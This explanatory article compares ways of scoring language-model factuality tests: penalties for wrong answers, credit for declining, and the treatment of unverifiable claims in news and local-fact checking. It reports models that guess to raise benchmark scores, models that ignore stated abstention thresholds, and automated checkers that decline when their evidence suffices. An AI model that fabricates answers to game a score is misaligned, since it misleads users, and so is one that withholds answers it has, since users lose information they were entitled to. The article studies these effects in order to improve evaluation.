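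Some of these denials may happen because a model treats the end of its training data as the present. Suzgun and colleagues quote the published standing instructions for two chatbots. Anthropic tells Claude that it often "can't know either way" about events after its cutoff and should say so, while xAI tells Grok that its knowledge is "continuously updated". An instruction like Anthropic's should discourage a model from accepting false events and from denying real ones, but xAI's could encourage Grok to treat old knowledge as current. The researchers don't claim that these instructions explain the results, and chatbots accessed through developer channels may not receive them.

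Like a test made up only of fake pictures, a test made up only of false claims may reward excessive suspicion. Suppose a tester asks two models about 50 false events and 50 real ones. Model A rejects 45 of the false events and 5 of the real ones. Model B rejects 48 of the false events and 30 of the real ones. Model B scores slightly higher on the false events alone, 96% against 90%, but across all 100 events Model A is right 90 times and Model B only 68.

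Questions with true premises need to resemble those with false premises in wording, date, subject and amount of coverage. They should also be equally surprising. If all the false events sound outlandish and all the real ones are routine, a model can score well by rejecting anything unusual, and it will then reject future real events that are as surprising as Maduro's capture.

NPR and NewsGuard could have paired "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" with "Why did Russia bomb the monastery?", but a model that attributes every attack to Russia would get both right. The test would also need some true stories from Russian, Chinese or Iranian state media, so that a model couldn't succeed by rejecting everything those outlets publish.

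## How to score correct, wrong and declined answers

Plain accuracy gives declined and fabricated answers the same score of zero. Other scoring rules score the two differently, so the choice of rule can change which model scores highest.

### Three grades

Many tests use a grading scheme from SimpleQA, a static benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI published in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). A judge model grades each reply as correct, wrong or declined. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

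| Grade | When it applies | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The reply contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | The reply contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk" |
| Not attempted | The reply doesn't give the whole reference answer but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

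Grading declined answers separately from wrong ones matters because models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they answer wrongly. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that o4-mini answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate but gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

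### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Plain accuracy gives zero for both wrong and declined answers, so a guess can't lower the score and may raise it. Guessing a stranger's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models still fabricate answers after post-training. Developers want high scores on well-known tests, and a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that declines.

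"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The paper argues that adding another test for fabrication would help little while the main ones still reward guessing, and proposes changing how the main ones are scored. Its mathematics shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not how much of the fabrication in real models comes from test scoring. Measuring that would take an experiment that trained the same model under different scoring rules.

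Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search fails to produce a confident answer. A system that finds nothing about yesterday's council vote gains as much by guessing as a model without search.

### What a wrong answer should cost

The remedy is to take away points for wrong answers, as some school and university entrance exams do. Suppose the tester wants a model to answer only when its chance of being right is greater than *t*. Kalai and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

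*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

On average, answering gains points when *p* is greater than the threshold *t* and loses points when it is smaller. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points on average. One that is 70% likely to be right is worth −0.2, so the model should decline.

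Now suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Model A always answers, and model B declines 40 times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 20 | 40 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −60 | 20 |

Model A has 10 more correct answers than model B and 30 more wrong ones, so the two tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is one third of a point, and B leads at any higher penalty. If the models did equally well on the 60 questions that B answered, A got 10 of the other 40 right, or 25%. A penalty of one third corresponds to a threshold of 25%, so the ranking depends on whether an answer with a 25% chance of being right is better than declining.

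Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If *c* answers are correct, *i* are incorrect and *n* are not attempted, the F-score is 2*c*/(2*c* + 2*i* + *n*). Model A gets 60% and model B 62.5%. The researchers warn that the F-score always favors guessing when the guess has at least a 50% chance of being right. Their formula implies that it also favors less likely guesses, because a guess raises the expected F-score once its chance of being right exceeds roughly half the model's current F-score. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4%, so any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right would have raised its expected score.

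That helps explain why GPT-4o had a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 35.0%, even though it answered 60.8% of the questions wrongly and Claude answered 36.1% wrongly. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Claude would have scored higher, at −7.2 compared with −22.6 for GPT-4o.

### The Omniscience Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a penalty of 1 in its Omniscience Index. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the test behind it, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer closed-book and are told that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. The index is

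100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

The score runs from −100 to 100, and models A and B would score 20 and 40. A fourth grade, "partially correct", covers answers that are accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. These answers neither add nor subtract points.

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, calls the index the Net Score. It leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the old version. Scores have still risen a lot since the first release. Around the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

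Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. With a Net Score of 46, it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Gemini therefore leads on Net Score, but Fable would come first if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined. In the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, so it answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly.

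The index is a poor measure of how well models know recent events, because fewer than 2% of the original questions concerned facts first available in 2025 and the models couldn't search. But a tester could use the same formula for questions about last week's news, with or without search.

Epoch AI, a research group, instead tells models to guess. Its page *SimpleQA Verified* describes a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so accuracy partly reflected how willing each model was to guess. Since August 2026, Epoch has added an instruction that begins, "This is a guessing game, not a test." Among the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. Plain accuracy is then a reasonable measure of what models know, but it doesn't measure whether they would admit to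 not knowing something.

### Do models follow a stated scoring rule?

Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the threshold in the instructions, because a penalty can change a model's behaviour during a test only if the model's input includes it. A model that follows the instruction should decline more questions as the threshold rises.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The instructions gave the threshold, *t*, and the scoring: *t* points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the same rule on a different scale, so it rewards the same decisions.

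With a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added one line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered the rate by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires. On average, the models' decisions on 13.5% of the questions were inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. For example, a model might decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one.

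With the added line, the models declined so often that they had little room to decline more, but four other models that declined between 38% and 66% of the questions hardly responded to the threshold either. In a simpler check, Moon gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct in the instructions. If that probability is 80%, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Because the models had been given the probability, they can't have scored this low from not knowing how likely the answer was to be right.

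Larger models have similar problems. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini with penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were often wrong.

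Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, keeping only answers given with enough stated confidence. Under penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score on that test from −0.54 to −0.09, after adjusting for the size of the penalty. Declining every question would still have scored higher, at 0. Overconfidence is part of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% and differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average. A model this overconfident would answer too often even if it followed the threshold exactly.

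An earlier experiment suggests that models find the scoring rule easier to apply when they don't also have to answer a difficult question. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, all since replaced, under a rule where correct answers earned nothing and wrong ones lost a point. The best strategy was always to decline, but the models declined only 6–42% of a set of difficult science questions. Offered a simple bet on the same terms, they declined 93–99% of the time. Splitting the task into separate steps for answering, estimating confidence and deciding whether to decline also helped, raising GPT-4o's average score on the science questions from −3.21 to −0.05 when wrong answers lost 8 points.

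The most capable models may do somewhat better. Moon describes a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below a model that declined everything.

A developer can instead apply the threshold with separate software that estimates whether each answer is right, but the estimates may not carry over to new questions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained such a filter for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA. Compared with a simpler filter, it let through more answers on that set (30.9% instead of 20.2%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% instead of 23.0%). On a different set of questions, it scored worse than declining every question would have. News questions change every week, so a filter tuned on last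 month's questions could have the same problem.

### Hedged, partly correct and outdated answers

Some replies are hard to sort into three grades. In Alder Creek, the fictional town from earlier examples, Ruth Calloway was mayor until the summer of 2026 and Dana Whitlock won the October election. Suppose a tester asks in November who the mayor is. The table applies SimpleQA's rules to several possible replies.

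| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| "Probably Dana Whitlock, but I'm not sure." | Correct |
| "Probably Martin Hale, but I'm not sure." | Incorrect |
| "Dana Whitlock, who won with 91% of the vote." (The percentage is invented.) | Correct |
| "Ruth Calloway." | Incorrect |
| "Ruth Calloway was mayor in April. I can't tell whether that has changed." | Not attempted |
| "I can't answer that without searching the web." | Not attempted |

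An answer gets the same grade whether or not the model hedges it. This stops a model from avoiding penalties by adding "I'm not sure" to every guess. But it also means that a tentative mistake is penalized as much as a confident one, although the tentative reply gives the user a reason to check. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is too simple, but consider it better than grading them only as right or wrong.

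A tester who wants to give models credit for admitting doubt can ask for a confidence percentage with every answer. The Brier score, which Terven and colleagues use to check their filter, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores about 0.90 if given with 95% confidence and 0.36 if given with 60%. Wei and colleagues found that models' stated confidence rose with their accuracy but was consistently too high.

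The score for a partly correct answer depends heavily on its wording. SimpleQA's grading instructions count "Malia" as an incorrect answer to a question asking for the names of Barack Obama's children, but a reply that names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other daughter counts as not attempted. This makes sense because the name alone implies that the list is complete. For a paper with about 120,000 citations, "113k" is incorrect, while "more than 50k" is not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference answer.

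The invented 91% is harder to catch because a judge model that sees only the reference answer "Dana Whitlock" has nothing to compare the percentage with. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) had people read the replies to 827 Arabic questions. A reply that answered the main question but added made-up facts was labelled a partial hallucination. A news test could do the same, or ask for the name alone and grade any longer explanation separately.

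SimpleQA avoids outdated answers by leaving out questions whose answers might change. A test of recent facts can't do that, so its grading instructions should cover outdated answers. "Ruth Calloway" on its own is wrong because the question asks for the current mayor, but it is worth counting separately from a fabrication such as "Martin Hale". A reply that gives Calloway's name with the correct date and a warning that it may be outdated is true and gives the user a starting point, so treating it as an abstention seems fair. If the question had asked who was mayor in April 2026, "Ruth Calloway" would be fully correct.

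### Declining without searching

SimpleQA treats "I can't answer that without searching the web" as an ordinary abstention. That is reasonable for a model with no search tool, but a system that could have searched has left the user without an answer that one query might have found.

Taking away points for abstaining brings back some of the incentive to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and an abstention loses half a point. A model should then answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 62.5%, compared with 75% if abstaining lost nothing. If an abstention loses as much as a wrong answer, as it does without a search under the Net Awareness Score, even a guess that is very unlikely to be right has a better expected score than declining.

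A safer rule uses the search log to score an abstention 0 if the system made a reasonable search first, and to deduct a small amount if it didn't. A system that doesn't know the answer can then avoid the penalty by searching, so it has no need to guess. The tester has to define a reasonable search, or a system could run one meaningless query before declining. A results table should list abstentions with and without a search separately.

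### Is the penalty arbitrary?

Any particular penalty for wrong answers is hard to defend. A wrong release date for a film may do almost no harm, while a wrong voting deadline could keep someone from voting. Wei and colleagues call the choice of penalty "somewhat arbitrary". Plain accuracy has the same problem because it sets the penalty at zero, and few users would agree that a made-up deadline is no worse than "I don't know".

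Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but think this is impractical because the harm varies with the question and the user. They argue that an arbitrary threshold is still fair if the instructions state it, since every model then has that information. In principle, one model could be the best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. The compliance studies weaken this argument, because a model that doesn't adjust to the stated threshold will do well at some penalties and badly at others.

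A simpler solution is to publish the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers. Readers can then apply a penalty for wrong answers that suits their own use, and testers can report the penalty at which two models' ranking reverses. That penalty is only about 0.04 points for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, so almost anyone who minds wrong answers at all should prefer the newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini. For Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 it is about half a point, and reasonable people could choose either.

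### Do penalties reward too much refusal?

A model that declines every question scores 0, which is better than a negative score. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have come fourth of 36 in their original ranking, but say that no real model behaves this way. The most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. Scores have also risen so much since then that a model scoring 0 would be far behind the leaders.

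Declining some questions can prevent wrong answers, but it can also withhold correct ones. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and it answered 29% of the PopQA questions. When they then made it guess the answers to the questions it had declined, they found that the instruction had blocked 88% of its wrong answers and 53% of its correct ones. By comparison, showing only the 56% of answers in which the model had stated the most confidence blocked 66% of the wrong answers and 18% of the correct ones.

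With a penalty of 1, these results give the "I don't know" instruction about 16 points per 100 questions and the confidence method about 20. With a penalty of 3, the instruction scores about 3 and the confidence method about −16. A high penalty can therefore favour a model that withholds more than half of what it knows. Withholding that much may be acceptable for medical advice, but it would make a news assistant frustrating to use.

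Zong and colleagues' forced guess is a good way to tell whether a model declines the right questions or declines indiscriminately. They take the share of wrong answers that the model withheld and subtract the share of correct answers that it withheld. A model that declines at random scores about 0, and so does one that declines everything. GPT-5 mini scores 0.35 with the "I don't know" instruction and 0.48 with the confidence method.

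The acceptable refusal rate also depends on whether the system can search. In a closed-book test about last week's events, a model is right to decline nearly every question because it has no access to the answers. If it declines just as often with a working search engine, it is failing at the task.

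## How to score claims that cannot be verified

Scoring rules for correct, wrong and declined answers work only if the tester knows the right answer, and with recent and local facts the tester often doesn't. A claim is unverifiable if the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. How a test counts such claims can reverse the ranking of two systems.

### Why a grader may be unable to decide

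Suppose a tester asks what the fictional town of Alder Creek agreed to pay for the old Harlow cannery. A system gives the correct price, $1.34 million, and adds four more claims.

| Claim | Why the grader can't settle it |
|---|---|
| "The town engineer put the cost of a new roof at $180,000." | There is no reference answer, and a search finds no other mention of the roof |
| "About 150 residents attended the meeting." | One report gives 90 and another "nearly 200" |
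| "The local newspaper opposed the purchase in an editorial." | The editorial is behind a paywall |
| "The sale will close in January." | The event is still unfolding |

A long reply can contain many claims that cannot be verified, and the reference answer covers none of them. Lost web pages are a particular problem for local facts, which may have appeared on only one page. Archives help but have gaps. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) used 100 claims from AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with an archive of web pages for each one. Annotators had cited web pages for 99 of the claims, but the archive held every cited page for only 39.

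### "Contradicted" and "not found"

A grader who finds no support for a claim may have found evidence against it or no evidence at all. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) separate these outcomes in *LLMpedia*. They had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopaedia articles from memory, then had a judge model check up to ten claims from each article in a sample. A claim is "supported" if the evidence states or directly implies it, "refuted" if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts it, and "insufficient" otherwise. For example, the claim that a school opened in 1920 is refuted if a page says it opened in 1850, but insufficient if the page gives only the school's location, however thorough the page is.

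Under this rule, missing evidence never counts as refutation. Without the rule, a judge model could mark most true statements about Alder Creek as false because few people have written about the town.

Judge models sometimes break the rule by marking a claim "refuted" when the evidence doesn't mention it. Saeed and Razniewski's software looked for "refuted" verdicts whose explanations contained phrases such as "does not mention" and changed them to "insufficient", which affected 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts. Saeed and Razniewski also had a person review 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia. The reviewer agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" verdicts, 88% of the "supported" ones and 82% of the "refuted" ones. These figures are approximate at best, because they don't match the published totals. Agreeing with 82% of the 33 "refuted" verdicts would mean the reviewer judged at least 27 claims refuted,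 but the totals show only 24 in the whole sample.

Simple software does much worse. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) reports an internal test of a method that scores a claim by how many words it shares with the evidence. The test paired each of 12 claims that the evidence didn't address with each of 64 that it contradicted, and the method put fewer than 1% of the pairs in the intended order. A likely reason is that a contradicting sentence shares most of its words with the claim, as "The school opened in 1850" does with "The school opened in 1920". A separate contradiction detector caught 52 of 59 contradicted claims in constructed examples. On real answers, its main version flagged only 33 of 59 that contained invented material, and it also flagged 46 of 137 that didn't.

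Graders also need to decide whether they are checking the claim or its citation. If a system cites the council minutes for the roof estimate and the minutes don't mention a roof, the citation doesn't support the estimate, but the estimate may still be right. Ozturk and Aydiner would score this claim as unsupported, while it would be labeled insufficient under Saeed and Razniewski's rule. Both labels are reasonable as long as readers don't take "unsupported" to mean "false".

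### What each treatment rewards

Suppose two systems each make 100 claims. System A has 60 supported, 10 refuted and 30 unverifiable claims, and system B has 40 supported, 2 refuted and 58 unverifiable claims.

| Treatment of unverifiable claims | A | B | What it assumes about them | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 86% | 95% | They are true as often as the verifiable claims | Claims that nobody can check |
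| Count as wrong | 60% | 40% | All are false | Well-documented facts from free sources |
| Give a quarter of a point | 67.5% | 54.5% | A quarter are true | Depends on what other faults earn |
| Report separately | 60, 10 and 30 | 40, 2 and 58 | Nothing | Depends on how readers combine the figures |
| Wait and grade later | Not yet known | Not yet known | Evidence will appear | Claims that turn out true, including lucky predictions |

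Excluding unverifiable claims puts B ahead, because only 42 of its 100 claims are then scored. B may be the more careful system, or it may have filled its replies with details that no page mentions. An invented roof estimate doesn't lower a system's score when unverifiable claims are excluded. Exclusion can also hide differences between models. In Saeed and Razniewski's study, which scored samples of articles that each model had generated, GPT-5-mini scored 97.8% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 94.1% when unverifiable claims were excluded. When all claims counted, the scores were 78.6% and 64.5%.

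Counting unverifiable claims as wrong removes the reward for padding and puts A ahead. But it also penalises a true fact from a paywalled local newspaper as heavily as a fabrication, which is a serious drawback in a test of local knowledge because a system would score best by leaving out local details.

A test can combine these treatments. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a test of long research reports, leaves out claims that can't be checked against a source and marks the rest "not supported" unless the evidence confirms them. One of its examples of a claim with no source is that some solar panels could withstand a Category 4 hurricane. Leaving such claims out creates an incentive to make bold statements without a citation, although a separate measure of evidence coverage should limit this. The sorting is also imperfect. The model used for it had an F1 score, which combines missed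 claims and false alarms, of 79%.

### Partial credit for a missing page

*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit for claims that cannot be verified. Nomad is a system that explores a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. A judge model measures how factual each report is by comparing every claim with the pages cited for it.

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
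| At least one cited page fully supports the claim | 1 |
| The best cited page supports part of it | 0.5 |
| The claim has no citation | 0.3 |
| The grader can't retrieve any of the cited pages | 0.25 |
| The grader can read a cited page, but none supports the claim | 0 |

Jia and colleagues give some credit when a citation is missing or its page is unavailable, because neither is direct evidence against the claim. That is fair to a system whose source disappeared after it replied. But it also rewards a system for leaving out a weak source, since it earns 0.3 with no citation and nothing if it cites the source. Ignoring partial support, adding a citation raises the expected score only if it has more than a 30% chance of fully supporting the claim.

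A made-up web address also earns 0.25, more than a real page that does not support the claim. A separate check of numbers in the reports has the same weakness on a smaller scale. A figure earns 0.1 if its cited pages are unavailable and nothing if it has no citation, and Jia and colleagues state that the unavailable pages include invented links. A tester who wants to use partial credit should look for the address in a web archive and give credit only when there is some sign that the page existed. An uncited claim should earn no more than a claim whose cited page has been lost.

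### Reporting coverage, or waiting

Ozturk and Aydiner propose reporting how many claims a grader could assess instead of choosing a value for the rest. Their main measure, the support rate, is the number of fully supported claims divided by all claims. Beside it they report assessment coverage, the share of claims with evidence that a grader could open and judge, and the conditional support rate, which is the share of those assessable claims that the evidence fully supports. Multiplying the last two gives the first:

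support rate = assessment coverage × conditional support rate.

If the grader could assess every claim except the unverifiable ones, system A has a support rate of 60%, coverage of 70% and a conditional rate of 86%. System B has 40%, 42% and 95%. B's conditional rate of 95% applies to less than half of its claims. Because the support rate includes every claim, a system can't raise it by hiding its evidence. Ozturk and Aydiner also count claims with no evidence attached separately from claims whose evidence the grader couldn't open, so a dead link isn't counted as a missing citation.

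Both researchers work for the organisation that develops the system they want to evaluate, and they haven't yet done the human grading their proposal requires. Neither fact affects the arithmetic. A more practical concern is that people who compare systems usually want one number, and picking one of the three scores still means choosing how to treat claims that can't be verified.

Waiting works well for claims about events that are still unfolding. If the town publishes its minutes in December, a grader can use them in January to
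check a claim that nobody could verify in November. But pages also disappear, and a later page may describe a later situation, so the grader has to judge the claim as of the day the system made it. A prediction such as "The sale will close in January" may also come true by luck. In a test of current models, a newer model may replace the one under test before the grades are final.

### Lower and upper bounds

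A tester can avoid assumptions about unverifiable claims by reporting the score as a range. The lower bound counts them all as false, and the upper bound counts them all as true.

| System | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% |
| B | 40% | 98% |

A's whole range lies inside B's, so we can't tell from these results which system made more true claims. B has 20 fewer claims confirmed as true but 28 more that are unverifiable. If the same share of each system's unverifiable claims is true, B made more true claims than A only if that share exceeds about 71% (20/28). The share may well differ between the systems, though, especially if one fabricates more.

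Bounds also help interpret Saeed and Razniewski's results. They randomly sampled 1,000 articles by GPT-5-mini and found Wikipedia pages for 567 of the subjects. In those 567 articles, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and had too little information to judge 30.5%. If the verdicts are right, the share of true claims is therefore between 68% and 99%.

The range widens as the subjects become more obscure. The model began with one article, then wrote about the subjects linked from it, and so on. One link away from the start, Wikipedia supported 94% of the claims and had too little evidence to judge 4%. Six links away, it supported 56% and had too little evidence to judge 43%, while the share of refuted claims stayed at 2% or below. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model isn't making more false claims about obscure subjects, and that the evidence doesn't cover the facts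 the model has learned.

That may be true, but the low refutation rate is weak evidence for it. A short page about an obscure person contains little that could contradict a claim, so an invented award or a wrong former employer would usually count as insufficient rather than refuted. When Wikipedia did confirm or contradict a claim about an obscure subject, the model was still right about 96.5% of the time. But the details that reach Wikipedia are the ones most likely to have appeared in the model's training data too, so its accuracy on the remaining details could be much lower. The judge model also read only the subject's own Wikipedia page, so a claim could count as insufficient even if another Wikipedia page confirmed it.

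A score can leave out subjects for which the grader found no usable evidence. For the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia page, Saeed and Razniewski searched other websites and found usable evidence for 311. They report that this evidence supported 57.6% of the claims about those 311 subjects. If the other 122 subjects are counted as having no supported claims, the share falls to about 41%, which is a lower bound for the whole group.

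### Why automated fact-checkers return "not enough information"

People can't check thousands of claims a day, so testers often use automated fact-checkers, which search for evidence and have a model judge it. Many of these systems can return "not enough information", but Pavlíček and colleagues found that this verdict often didn't mean the search had failed.

One study tested Qwen 3.5, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, on 293 claims. Most concerned Wikipedia topics, and 100 were real-world claims from AVeriTeC. The system first searched small collections built from the evidence that human annotators had used, so the evidence was easy to find. It returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled true or false, although the model had the complete evidence in its input for 33 of them.

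In 15 of the 33 cases, the model itself abstained, usually because it required an explicit statement where the annotators had accepted an inference. For example, it had evidence that some AVeriTeC claims came from satirical or fake news sites, but replied that the pages had no information about the event itself. In other cases it didn't take a simple step such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage.

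A strict rule against treating a lack of confirmation as refutation may encourage this kind of caution. If a rumour's only source is a satirical site, there may never be a page stating that the event didn't happen, yet most people would reasonably call the rumour false. Testers should decide in advance whether a satirical origin counts as evidence that a claim is false.

In the other 18 cases, the model gave a true-or-false verdict and a later software check replaced it with "not enough information". Sometimes the model had contradicted itself. For example, one claim was that Labor Day can't honour workers' contributions. The model found a sentence saying that it does and reasoned that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, the software withdrew the verdict instead of correcting it.

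The most harmful check looked for claims about what someone had said. It withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct. One claim was that officials had declared the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, by 11 March 2020. The model had correctly rejected it using a page that reported no confirmed cases there on that date, but the check withdrew the verdict because the claim contained the word "declared". In another case, the check treated the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" as a verb. Across all the AVeriTeC claims, the checks reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

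The problem extends beyond one small model. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same evidence for the same claims, and each answered "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims labeled true or false. Larger models didn't consistently abstain less often. But the researchers didn't check whether the evidence in this comparison was complete, so some of these abstentions may have been justified.

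### When the checker should have abstained

The system made the opposite error when Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with much larger ones, including all of Wikipedia as it stood when the test was created. For 65 of the Wikipedia claims, the correct verdict was "not enough information". The system got 49 of these right with the small collections and only 14 with the full Wikipedia. In 48 of its 51 errors with the full Wikipedia, it returned "supported" or "refuted".

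The small collections had made abstaining easy because they contained nothing about the subject of 39 of the 65 claims. The full Wikipedia has pages about the subject that don't settle the claim, and the model apparently inferred too much from them. A few of its verdicts may have been right, since the annotators could have missed evidence. Local claims often present the same problem. A search for the cannery's roof will find pages about the cannery, and a judge model may treat them as confirmation.

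These results come from claims that the researchers had also used while developing the system, so the exact percentages may not carry over to new claims. Repeating a check is still worthwhile because the model can give a different verdict on identical input. This happened for 20 of the 293 claims when the researchers reran the system on the small collections.

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested whether letting a checker answer "uncertain" makes it more reliable. The checker used GPT-5.4 with web search, academic search and code execution. On 95 claims, it answered "uncertain" 6 times and was right on 97.8% of the rest, or 91.6% of all claims if "uncertain" counts as wrong. A simpler checker that used the same model with ordinary web search, and had to answer every time, was right on 97.9%.

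The percentages imply that each checker gave exactly two wrong verdicts, while the simpler one gave 93 correct verdicts and the abstaining one gave 87. No penalty for wrong answers would put the abstaining checker ahead, so these results don't show the trade-off Yang describes between answering more claims and answering them reliably. The claims are also a poor test of abstention. GPT-5.4 got 92 of the 95 right without any search, and every claim had a definite answer, so "uncertain" could never be the correct verdict. A better test would include claims that people had tried and failed to verify.

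An abstention is more useful if it explains what is missing. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang et al., 2026) describes a system that checks claims in research papers. When the evidence is too thin, the system labels a claim "Unverified" and names the missing materials. When the evidence is equally strong on both sides, it labels the claim "Questioned" and lists both sides for a human reviewer. On 300 papers, it approved 6.8% of the flawed or questionable claims, compared with 15.3% for OpenAI's Codex using the same underlying model. It also recognised slightly fewer of the sound claims (77.6% against 81.7%). The same two labels would suit a news test, where a grader could learn from a note such as "no copy of the engineer's report" what to look for next.

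### Grading an unverifiable local claim

A grader could apply this to the roof estimate. Suppose the system wrote, "The town engineer put the cost of a new roof at $180,000," and cited a page on the town's website.

| Step | What the grader does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | Saves the reply, the time and a copy of the cited page | Reasoning; Ozturk and Aydiner propose keeping similar records |
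| 2. Search | Looks for repair estimates for the cannery without using the figure | Published method, but no measurement of its benefit |
| 3. Check the cited page | Notes whether it supports the claim, contradicts it, doesn't mention it or won't open | Published methods, with some human checks of the verdicts |
| 4. Look again | Rereads the evidence before recording "not found" | Published evidence from Pavlíček and colleagues |
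| 5. Judge the confidence | Compares the system's wording with the evidence | Reasoning and an untested proposal |
| 6. Escalate | Asks the town clerk or a local reporter | Reasoning |

The grader should save the cited page as soon as the system replies, even if nobody will read it for a week, because the page may change before grading. Leaving the claimed figure, such as $180,000, out of the search makes it easier to find a different one. Saeed and Razniewski do something similar by searching only for the subject's name, so that the model's own article can't influence which evidence the judge model sees.

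If two reports conflict, the grader should first check that both figures cover the same thing, such as the cost of a roof alone. Agreement among several websites adds no evidence if they all copied one original report. If a real conflict remains, the grader should record both figures instead of choosing the more common one.

Before accepting "not found", the grader should check whether the evidence settles the claim indirectly. For example, a budget that lists $540,000 for three identical roofs would support an estimate of $180,000 each. A second grader, or a second run of an automated checker, can catch claims that were carelessly marked "not found".

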